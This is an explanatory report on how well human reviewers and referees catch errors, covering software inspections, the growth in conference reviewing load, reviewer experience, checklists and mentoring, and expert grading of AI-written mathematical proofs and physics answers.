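Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used records in which programmers had logged each defect and the stage at which they found it. Reading speed significantly affected the share of defects that reviews removed. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. But the programmers were reviewing their own work, mostly short exercises for a course. Someone else might notice mistakes that the author can't see, or might need more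 time to understand the program.

Cohen (2006), in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, studied about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Reviewers who read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually reported fewer defects per line than average. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so some of the fast readers may have had simpler or cleaner code. Cohen's company sold code review software, which gave it a reason to recommend more careful reviewing.

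These speeds help explain why the Kepler referees didn't read all the code. At 200 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 935 hours, or 23 weeks of full-time work, to read the 187,000 lines that Hales and Ferguson wrote. If the programmers' results are any guide, that reader might still have missed nearly half of the defects.

### More papers for each reviewer

Submissions to AI conferences have grown so fast that organisers have struggled to find reviewers. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICLR have grown even faster. In October 2026 Hiemstra (2026) posted on Mastodon that the 2027 conference had received 60,000 submissions, about three times as many as the year before. He attached a post by Denny Zhou, who said this was more than in all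 previous years combined.

The burden on each reviewer also depends on how many new reviewers the organisers recruit. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives figures for AAAI, another large AI conference, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) gives them for ICML, a machine-learning conference. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review) covers a shared reviewing system for language technology conferences.

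| Conference or reviewing round | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2026 | Nearly 29,000 | 28,000 | 1.0 |
| ICML 2026 | Over 24,000 | 17,000 | 1.4 |
| ACL Rolling Review, January | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1.2 |
| ACL Rolling Review, May | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1.6 |

Every submission needs several reviews, so each person has to write several times the number in the last column. The AAAI figure covers the whole programme committee and may include people who supervise reviewers.

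At ACL Rolling Review, submissions rose by 62% between the January and May rounds, while the number of reviewers rose by 23%. If each reviewer had the same number of hours in both rounds, the time for each paper would have fallen by 24%. The number of qualified area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, rose only from 1,415 to 1,424, so each had to handle about 12 papers instead of seven. The organisers responded by requiring authors to do more reviewing.

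At AAAI, by contrast, the average load fell, because submissions roughly doubled in a year while the committee tripled. But most of the committee must have been new. According to Verma, early-career researchers, including many graduate students, do much of the reviewing in academia. The next results suggest that inexperience may not make reviewers worse.

Journals seem to be under similar pressure. Hansen (2026) writes in *The Pressure Point* that submissions are outpacing reviewing capacity, a problem that Sage, Silverchair and the American Physical Society's publishers discussed at Frankfurt. Silverchair sells software that journals use to manage submissions.

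None of these organisations measured whether busier reviewers missed more errors. Bianchi and colleagues found a rise in mistakes in machine-learning papers, but hurried authors alone could have caused it.

### Reviewers' ratings over the years

In the largest study of how individual reviewers change, Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch (2011) analysed nearly 15,000 reviews that about 1,500 people wrote for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 1994 and 2008. Editors had rated each review on a five-point scale. According to Davis's summary in *That Certain Age* (2011), ratings fell by an average of 0.04 points a year, and 92% of the reviewers got worse. The best reviewers declined too, by about 0.03 points a year.

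The decline is small. A reviewer's score would take ten years to fall by 0.4 points. The researchers in the BMJ trial thought this was the smallest difference that would matter to an editor, although they used a different scale. The journal's overall average did not fall, because new reviewers scored higher than the people they replaced.

Callaham and McCulloch suggested that ageing might be part of the cause. Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) explains that they meant the decline that researchers have documented in practising doctors. They also suggested that senior people have more demands on their time and less reason to care about unpaid reviewing. Davis finds this second explanation more convincing. It also fits the data better, because the study covered only 14 years and many of the reviewers were probably young when they started.

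Some of the decline could also come from how editors choose reviewers. Editors are more likely to keep using someone whose first few reviews were unusually good. Even if that person's ability never changes, their later reviews will tend to be closer to their usual standard.

Readers of Davis's post also objected that the journal had sorted its reviewers into three tiers and pushed them to finish sooner, so working conditions changed during the study. They added that editors may have been rating helpfulness, in which case a senior researcher who correctly says in two lines that a paper should be rejected would score lower than a junior one who writes three pages of suggestions. Davis replied that Callaham and McCulloch had tracked changes in the same individuals and allowed for differences between editors.

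The objection about helpfulness matters most here, because a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean more missed errors. But in 1998 Callaham and colleagues reported that the journal's ratings of its reviewers correlated with the number of planted errors those reviewers found. So detection may decline slightly over a career, though the 2011 study didn't measure it directly.

The results suggest that editors needn't worry much about replacing experienced reviewers with newer ones. Black and colleagues also found that BMJ editors gave younger reviewers higher ratings. Similarly, mathematics editors told Greiffenhagen that younger referees check proofs more thoroughly.

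### What experiments on watching and searching suggest

Psychologists have measured tiredness and inattention much more directly, but in very different tasks. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small jumps, and to press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. The share of double jumps they missed rose by about ten percentage points after the first half hour, and most of the decline in performance had happened by the end of the first hour.

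The decline should be smaller for reviewers. Mackworth's volunteers couldn't pause, and a double jump was gone as soon as it happened, whereas a tired reviewer can stop and reread the passage the next day. But reviewers have to decide for themselves when to stop, and someone who wants to finish a long report tonight may not notice that their attention has slipped.

Another series of experiments is more relevant because it tested how often people miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

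People searching for a tool that rarely appears get used to answering no, and they answer quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of the misses were slips of the hand. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the effect of rarity disappeared. Later experimenters found that the effect often persisted in harder searches, so slips can't explain all of it.

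The results for radiologists are also mixed. *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur and colleagues, 2003) varied how often abnormalities appeared in a set of chest X-rays and found no significant effect on how well readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones. That measure of accuracy can stay the same even if readers become more reluctant to report abnormalities and therefore miss more of them.

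In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening caseload, where cancer is rare, over nine months. Radiologists doing their normal work missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a test, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because people can be more careful when they know they are being tested.

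If reviewers behave the same way, the planted-error experiments overstate how well they catch errors, because most of the test papers contained many errors and major errors are much rarer in real papers. A referee can go years without seeing a proof fail, and may come to expect the next one to be correct. Even for the mathematicians at Loughborough, half the arguments had a clear mistake.

But the comparison is only suggestive, because a person searching a picture gives one answer within seconds, while a reviewer spends hours on a text and nearly always finds something to criticise, even if only a typo or an unexplained step. Those small finds may keep the reviewer alert, or they may satisfy the urge to find fault and make the reviewer less inclined to look for serious errors. An editor could test the comparison by planting the same serious error in an otherwise sound paper and sending it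 to two groups of regular reviewers, one that had recently received many flawed papers and one that had received hardly any.

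## How much do more reviewers, checklists and training help?

A second reviewer usually finds errors that the first one missed, but each further reviewer adds less than they would if reviewers missed errors independently, because people tend to miss the same ones. Checklists help people notice missing information but also cause more false alarms. Trials of mentoring have found no improvement in reviews, and editors can barely predict how well someone will review from their rank and experience.

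### What each extra reviewer adds

Suppose reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding any given error, about the average in the BMJ trial. The chance that three reviewers all miss an error is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so together they would find 66% of the errors, and ten reviewers would find 97%.

This assumes all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding an easy error and a 10% chance of finding a hard one, and that half the errors are hard. One reviewer still finds 30% of the errors on average, but three find only 57% and ten find 83%. Ten reviewers catch almost all the easy errors and 65% of the hard ones. It would take 22 reviewers to catch 90% of the hard ones.

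Some errors may be invisible to everyone in a field, perhaps because they all believe the same false lemma. The last column of the table shows the results if 40% of errors are invisible in this way and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of the others.

| Reviewers | All errors equally easy | Half easy, half hard | 40% invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 45% |
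| 3 | 66% | 57% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 60% |

The first row is the same in every column, so an experiment that reports only the average reviewer's detection rate can't show how much a second or third reviewer would add. But the first column is too optimistic, because some errors are harder to find than others. In the BMJ trial, reviewers reported biased randomisation much more often than other errors. Voevodsky's false lemma was so hard to spot that nobody noticed it for years.

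Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms, which are less likely to overlap than real finds. Suppose a paper has ten errors, all equally easy to find, and each reviewer finds three of them and raises two false alarms that nobody else raises. For one reviewer, 60% of the list is real. Ten reviewers together find nearly all the errors but also raise 20 false alarms, so only about a third of their combined list is real.

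### Do two reviewers find different errors?

The best data come from software inspections, in which several people separately read a program or design document and list its defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review which found that inspections catch 57% of defects on average. It also describes an experiment by Adam Porter and colleagues that compared teams of one, two and four inspectors. Two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four did little better than two.

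If inspectors were independent and each found 30% of the defects, two would find 51% and four would find 76%. Porter's larger teams may have gained so little because their inspectors missed the same defects. People may also try less hard when they know three others are reading the same code.

To test how much individual reviewers differ, security researchers hired 30 web developers to check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have been a difference in how readily they reported anything suspicious.

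### Estimating the errors nobody found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. Software engineers began using this method, called capture-recapture, for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two reviewers' lists of errors take the place of the two catches, and an error on both lists counts as a marked animal caught again.

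Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all errors, then 10 must be half of the total, which is 20. In general,

estimated total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) ÷ finds in common.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain unseen.

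The method assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first one did. Errors that are easy for one reviewer are usually easy for the other, so their lists overlap more than the method assumes and the estimate is too low. Suppose a paper has 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one, as before. Each reviewer finds 12 errors on average, and an average of 5.2 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 12 × 12 ÷ 5.2, or about 28 errors, when there are 40. The reviewers have found about 19 between them, so they would think 9 were left when there are 21.

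Errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate. If the paper contained another 20 of them, neither reviewer's list would change, so the estimate would stay the same.

The estimate can also be too high. If a statistician checks the analysis and a physician checks the medicine, they may find few of the same errors even if together they find nearly all of them. False alarms also inflate the estimate. Suppose three of the first reviewer's 12 errors and two of the second's 10 were false alarms, and none of these were on both lists. The calculation should then have been 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 12 errors, leaving one unseen instead of four. Before using the formula, someone therefore has to check the lists for false alarms and decide when two differently worded comments describe the same error.

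An older version of the method needs only one reviewer. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting known defects in a program before testing it. If testers find 80% of the planted defects, they have presumably found about 80% of the natural ones too. Other researchers objected that planted defects are much easier to find, which would again make the estimate too low.

### How accurate were the estimates?

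*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested these estimates on documents whose defects were already known. The data came from experiments at a NASA centre, where six to eight professionals had inspected each of eight documents. The documents were specifications for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite software, in slightly different versions. Each contained 15 to 29 real defects, which had been made while writing the documents or discovered later in development. The experimenters had put these defects back in for the inspections.

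Briand and colleagues then formed every possible team of two inspectors, three inspectors and so on, and compared the estimates with the true numbers of defects. With two inspectors, the simple formula's estimate was typically 45% too low, which would mean 16 for a document with 29 defects. Two other formulas were typically 36% and 52% too low. With three inspectors, the same formulas were still 28% to 34% too low.

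An estimate that is 45% too low means the two inspectors found about 1.8 times as many of the same defects as they would have if all defects were equally easy to find. That figure slightly overstates the overlap, because the simple formula fails when two inspectors find none of the same defects, which happened in 27 of the 139 pairs.

With at least four inspectors, formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find than others typically estimated the number of defects to within 20%. Some of the formulas occasionally went badly wrong, and one estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues concluded that teams of fewer than four should not rely on the method, and few journals ask four or more people to review a paper.

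If two-person estimates are usually 45% too low, multiplying them all by 1.8 would correct the typical estimate but not each individual one. When Briand and colleagues tried this kind of correction, it brought the typical error close to zero but roughly tripled the variance of the estimates. For individual documents, the corrected figures were often far too high or still far too low.

Asking inspectors to guess what share of the defects they have found is much simpler and may work about as well. Briand and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the typical guess was neither too high nor too low. Individual guesses could still have been wrong, and a team might guess high to avoid rereading the document.

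Even a poor estimate of how many errors remain can help reviewers decide whether to inspect a document again. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 different conditions and found that one version of the formula led to better decisions than never inspecting anything twice, which was the usual practice. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, over half of the respondents had never reinspected anything. Reviewers' shared blind spots make the estimates too low, so a high estimate is a good reason to look again, but a low one is weak evidence that few errors remain.

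### Adding a statistician

Experiments at journals have mostly tested whether an extra reviewer with a particular job improves the published paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools two trials in which *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, added a statistician to the usual reviewers of randomly chosen manuscripts. The final papers scored 0.58 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average paper above about 72% of those that had only the usual review. The two trials included only 105 manuscripts, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98).

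The same journal tested reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should include, such as how the researchers chose the sample size. Suggesting that reviewers use them made no difference. Cobo, Cortés and colleagues therefore added a separate review in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011). Cobo, a senior statistician, compared each manuscript with the relevant guideline and sent its authors a list of what was missing, averaging 13.5 suggestions. This took about 70 minutes per paper.

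The researchers randomly assigned 51 papers to receive the extra review and 41 to receive only the usual reviews. Three junior statisticians then rated each paper's quality before and after revision on a five-point scale. Quality improved in 43% of the papers with the extra review and 20% of the others. But the average gain from the extra review was only 0.25 points, and the confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.54, includes zero. Four papers in the comparison group received the extra review by mistake. Counting them with the papers assigned to get it raises the gain to 0.33 points and puts the whole interval above zero, but the comparison is then no longer fully random.

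It is hard to say how much this has to do with errors. The raters judged how well each paper described the research, and most of the specific items on their scale came straight from the kind of guideline that Cobo had used, so authors had in effect been told how their papers would be scored. Even so, they followed the ordinary reviewers' suggestions more closely than Cobo's. Some omissions, such as a planned sample size that nobody worked out, may be too late to fix by the time a paper reaches a journal.

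A pooled analysis of this trial and the earlier one showed no clear benefit from checklists, with a gain of 0.19 standard deviations and a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.61. That average is not very informative because it mixes two different remedies, asking busy reviewers to use a checklist and giving the checklist to someone whose only job is to apply it.

### Novices with a checklist

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist with 119 junior researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each took a short online course and then assessed one trial manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool that breaks the checklist into yes-or-no questions. Chauvin and colleagues asked them to take no more than 30 minutes.

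The novices judged nine items. Eight concerned whether the manuscript gave enough information on matters such as randomisation, blinding and harms. The ninth was whether the authors had switched the primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure, after registering their plans. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews supplied the correct answers. Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices with the journals' own reviewers, who averaged 2.5 per manuscript, and counted an item as reported if any of the manuscript's reviewers had raised it.

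The novices classified an average of 6.39 of the nine items correctly, and the usual reviewers classified 5.03. The two groups differed much more in what they found than these averages suggest.

| | Novices with the checklist | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate items reported, of 421 | 352 (84%) | 80 (19%) |
| Adequate items wrongly reported, of 650 | 241 (37%) | 131 (20%) |
| Share of reports that were right | 59% | 38% |
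| Switched primary outcomes found, of 36 | 22 (61%) | 4 (11%) |

The usual reviewers commented on adequate items about as often as on inadequate ones, so their comments did not help an editor tell which items were inadequate. Because most items were adequate, a reviewer who never reported a problem would have classified 5.46 items correctly. The novices beat that score by less than one item per paper, and the usual reviewers scored below it.

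This comparison is rather unfair to the usual reviewers. Nobody had asked them to check these nine items, and they also had to assess the rest of the paper. Some of their supposed false alarms may have been reasonable requests, since the experts counted an item as inadequate only if the missing information would be a real obstacle to a systematic review. The novices also knew they were taking part in a study.

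The checklist worked best for questions with a clear answer. Novices recognised 89% of the manuscripts that reported their trial registration inadequately, and wrongly criticised only 5% of the others. But they judged the reporting of harms inadequate in almost every manuscript, including 92% of those where the experts found it adequate.

The most impressive result is that the novices found over five times as many switched outcomes as the usual reviewers. A switch can undermine a trial's main conclusion, because authors who measure ten outcomes and promote the most favourable one can make a useless treatment look effective. The novices found more switches largely because the tool made them compare the manuscript with the trial register, which most reviewers presumably could have done if told to.

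In one experiment, 146 programmers reviewed code that contained a security flaw, then reviewed it again after the researchers told them what to look for. The prompt helped, but many still couldn't find the flaw when the code didn't suggest an obvious attack. A checklist can direct a reviewer's attention, but it can't supply the understanding needed to recognise an unfamiliar error. A checklist for proofs would need an item such as "check whether each lemma is true", which every referee already knows to do.

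### Mentoring

The gain from training in the BMJ trial was small and faded within months, so researchers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tried mentoring. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers to receive either the journal's usual written advice or the same advice plus a mentor from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, the mentor reviewed the same manuscript and the two could discuss it by phone or email.

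Editors gave the 24 mentored reviewers an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, and the 22 others 3.4. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so this small trial can't rule out a gain of half a point, which would be worth having. Houry and colleagues nevertheless considered their trial precise enough to make a missed benefit unlikely. The mentoring was also fairly light, with an average of 2.6 contacts between mentor and newcomer over the three reviews.

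A trial with planted errors had a similar result. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), Wong, Strowd and colleagues gave 78 trainee neurologists five manuscripts to review, each with ten planted errors. Half of the trainees were supposed to discuss their reviews with a senior colleague. The researchers rated the quality of the reviews, which did not differ significantly between the groups, but did not use the number of errors found as an outcome. They also tested the trainees' statistical knowledge twice. Scores fell in both groups, from 66% to 55% overall, perhaps because the second test was harder or the trainees were tired of the study. Only 44 of the 78 trainees reviewed the last manuscript.

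The mentored trainees still felt they had learned more about research methods, rating this 3.69 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for the others. Most participants in the BMJ training also expected it to improve their reviews. Participants' opinions of such courses are therefore poor evidence that the courses help them find errors.

### Choosing better reviewers

If training does so little, editors might do better by choosing different reviewers. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) asked 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their academic rank, training, grants and other experience. They used the answers to try to predict how editors had rated the 2,856 reviews these reviewers wrote over four years.

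A statistical model that used reviewers' backgrounds to predict the quality of their reviews did hardly better than guessing. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, it would have picked the acceptable one 52% of the time. When it had to tell an excellent review from a satisfactory one, the figure was at most 53%. Academic rank and formal training in appraising research made no significant difference. Reviewers who worked in university hospitals wrote somewhat better reviews. In the simpler comparisons, so did those who had finished their medical training within the past ten years.

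Part of the reason may be that the journal's editors had already stopped using reviewers who regularly received low ratings. Only 7% of the reviews in the study were unacceptable. The results show that rank is a poor guide to quality among competent reviewers, but they don't show that an editor could pick doctors at random and do just as well.

Callaham and Tercier found four earlier studies, which agreed on little except that younger reviewers and those at universities tended to do better. In one, reviewers had an 87% chance of producing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a leading institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper, and a 7% chance if they met none of these conditions. However, only 4% of the reviewers met all four, and the editors who rated the reviews may have been kinder to people they knew. In another of the studies, Black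 and colleagues' study of BMJ reviewers, youth and training in epidemiology or statistics together explained only 2% of the variation in review quality.

Reviewers differ in how many errors they find, as the wide spread of scores in the BMJ trial showed, but an editor can't tell from a CV who will find more. Callaham and Tercier therefore recommend that all but the smallest journals rate every review, so that editors can choose reviewers by the quality of their past reviews. They add that even reviewers with excellent average ratings sometimes write poor reviews.

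## How well do experts judge proofs and answers written by AI?

Mathematicians who refereed AI-written proofs in 2026 mostly agreed about which ones to accept, but the proofs contained no planted errors, so nobody knows how many errors the referees missed. Experts have marked correct AI answers as wrong because their own solutions contained mistakes. At least one expert has missed a false claim in fluent AI writing, but no experiment has tested whether errors are harder to find in AI writing than in human writing.

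### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The most careful refereeing of AI proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. One system lost an answer to a technical fault, which left 39 proofs of up to 12 pages each. Thirty referees, three for each problem, graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees graded each proof, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict.

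| Verdict | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any complaints are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | The approach is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Under the editors' rule, a proof with a gap needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the gap without wanting to see the correction. This gave referees a common standard for how much an author may leave out, a question that had divided the mathematicians at Loughborough.

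According to the editors' summaries, the referees agreed on a recommendation for 22 of the proofs and split on two. For one of those two, a referee called the proof flawless and another asked for minor revisions. For the other, the referees debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. The other 15 summaries don't give each referee's recommendation, but none describes a proof that one referee would have passed and another failed.

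Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) later used the referees' reports to test AI proof checkers in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, and the proofs they selected give another indication of how well the referees agreed. They left out one system whose proofs were full of errors, and kept a proof only if all its referees thought it had a major flaw or all called it flawless. This left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. If the system they left out was Princeton's Momus, which had nine of its ten proofs rejected, then the other three systems had exactly 13 failed proofs, and the referees agreed about every one. Those three systems also received all five flawless verdicts, but only three of these were unanimous. The referees therefore agreed more about whether a proof worked than about how good it was.

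These referees agreed with each other much more than journal referees usually do, but their task was also easier. Five of the 22 failed proofs included an admission that they were incomplete, and two more were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer. Some referees compared the proofs with the problem author's own solution, which a journal referee never has. The referees also worked in the same room at Harvard and could ask each other to clarify points of mathematics, although the editors told them to reach their own judgements.

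Abouzaid and colleagues don't report how long the referees spent on each proof. The meeting lasted two days, and grading finished three days later. Each of the 39 proofs received two or three reports, so the average referee wrote 2.6 to 3.9 reports. If the referees worked only at the meeting, for eight hours a day, they had about four to six hours for each proof. Referees for mathematics journals typically spend eight to ten hours, often on much longer papers.

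We know even less about what the referees missed. Barkallah and colleagues counted 24 different errors in the reports on the 13 flawed proofs and treated that list as complete, but some referees may have stopped looking once they had found a fatal flaw. The 17 proofs that passed matter more, because if any of them contains a serious error, every referee who read it missed it, and we can't tell that from the reports.

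### Gaps behind citations

The referees often complained that the AI systems explained routine steps in great detail and hurried through the hardest ones. A system would write that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that did not contain the result. In at least seven of the 22 failed proofs, a false or irrelevant citation hid the main problem.

The clearest case was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a geometry problem set by Larry Guth of MIT. The answer cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper it named, one of Guth's earlier ones. The supposed theorem was almost the same as the statement to be proved, so the rest of the proof was easy. All three referees noticed the error, but someone who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the deduction.

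The same system made a subtler error on a problem about a quantity that changes randomly over time. The task was to decide whether the process could have more than one invariant distribution, meaning a pattern of probabilities that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT started with one such distribution and cited a result about how the process behaves from different starting points. It wrote that the result held for every starting point, but it holds only for almost every one, which allows exceptions as long as the first distribution gives them zero probability. A second invariant distribution could give all its probability to those exceptions, so the proof had not ruled one out. All three referees rejected the proof, but the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

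Checking claims like these can take far longer than writing them. One proof included a "fact" about matroids (abstract structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors) with two citations to support it. One cited work covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the claim and decided that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They also raised at least one false alarm, when a referee questioned a step in a proof about Möbius bands that follows immediately from a textbook formula.

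First Proof changed its scoring for the third batch, released in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, reports that a wrong proof presented as complete could now score below zero for correctness, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero.

### Larger collections of graded proofs

Thirty-nine proofs are too few to measure referees' error rates precisely. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses 1,000 human-graded proofs. Three AI judges also graded them, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. The AI result differed from the human grade on 121 proofs. The AI judges passed 45 that the human grader had failed, and did the reverse for the other 76.

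A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human grader on 22 and with the judges on 18. If GPT-5.5 was right every time and those 40 were typical, the human grader wrongly passed or failed about 6% of the 1,000 proofs. This estimate is shaky because it ignores any mistakes that the human and the judges both made, and assumes there was a right answer in each case.

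Many of the disputed proofs may not have had a single correct grade. Some of the disagreements were about whether a contestant in the International Mathematical Olympiad may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The judges could also award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had to round a mostly correct proof up or down. In 32 of the 45 cases where the judges passed a proof and the human grader did not, the human had given it four or five points. None of this shows how often two human graders would agree, which would be the most useful figure for judging the grades.

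Experts can judge AI-written proofs well when they are told where to look for errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge reported errors in 29 proofs written by Claude Opus, and experts confirmed the errors in 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the AI's proof with a more extensive human one and wrongly objected that a case was missing. Checking a reported error is a much narrower task than searching a proof for errors, so we can't tell how many of the confirmed errors the experts would have found on their own.

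### A condition the wrong way round

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions that an internal version of its model Astra had produced for ten open problems, along with versions of the proofs in Lean (reported on Willison's blog, 2026). One of the problems was about quantum parallel repetition. Two players who share entangled particles but can't talk to each other answer questions in a game they cannot always win. The problem is to determine how quickly their chance of winning every copy of the game falls as they play more copies at once.

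Later that month, a note pointed out that the written proof had a condition reversed. The condition belongs to a step that picks out a few copies of the game so that, once the players have won those, they are very likely to win any other. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) uses a step of the same kind, with the condition the right way round:

1. Start with no copies chosen.
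2. Suppose the players have won all the chosen copies. If their chance of winning some other copy is then less than 1 − ε, choose that copy too.
3. Repeat until there are no such copies left.

Each new choice multiplies the chance of winning all the chosen copies by less than 1 − ε. But that chance can never fall below p, the chance of winning every copy in the game. If the procedure chooses k copies, then p ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏ, and so

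k ≤ log(1/p) ÷ −log(1 − ε).

If p is 0.1% and ε is 10%, the procedure chooses at most 65 copies, even if there are a million. When it stops, the players have at least a 90% chance of winning each remaining copy.

Replacing "less than" with "at least" in the second line breaks the proof. Suppose there are 100 copies, and a single coin toss decides whether the players win all of them or lose all of them. The correct procedure chooses one copy, because the players have only a 50% chance of winning it. Once they have won that copy, they are certain to win the other 99, so the procedure stops. The reversed procedure stops immediately without choosing any, because no copy has at least a 90% chance of being won. The players' chance of winning each copy is still 50%, but the proof would treat it as at least 90%.

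Flipping the inequality back repairs the step. By most of the definitions used so far, this is a minor error, even though the text as written is false. An expert who has seen the method before might easily read the condition as it should be and miss the error.

But it isn't clear that any outside expert had read the proof closely before its release. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016, was an obvious choice of referee. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), posted the day after the release, Yuen wrote that he and a couple of others had received the text a few days earlier, but he had been too busy to look at it. He presumed that the proof was correct, partly because there was supposedly a version in Lean. He also complained that it spent pages on routine preparation and then introduced its main idea without drawing attention to it. We can't count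 the reversed condition as an error he missed, because he hadn't refereed the proof.

OpenAI had arranged for experts to read an earlier result much more closely. In May 2026 one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof's correctness in a companion paper, which also gave a simpler version of the argument. Few AI proofs get that much attention. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, told Quanta that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked, and that no human has read or will read. Nie, Ye and colleagues (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, 2026) ran their checking program on 11 of OpenAI's preprints,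 and it reported mistakes in all of them.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

Examiners need a correct answer of their own to mark a question with a single numerical answer, even though comparing two numbers seems much easier than marking a proof. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems whose answers nobody could easily guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. One contributor spent about a day adapting an earlier calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four.

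OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly when it had access to the web. Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. The physicists corrected their solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

Chandra and colleagues don't say how many "several" was. If it was at least three, the experts had been wrong on at least 6% of their own problems, and Astra's original score was 46 out of 50 or lower. Few such errors are likely to remain, because Astra's answers now match the experts' on 49 problems, and different mistakes rarely lead to the same unusual number. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes the match slightly weaker evidence.

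When Astra and an expert disagreed, Astra was nearly always right. Trusting the model over the expert would be a bad rule for weaker models. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved only 21 of the 50 problems under the same conditions, and some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. An examiner who doesn't know how good a model is can't tell from a disagreement which of them is probably wrong.

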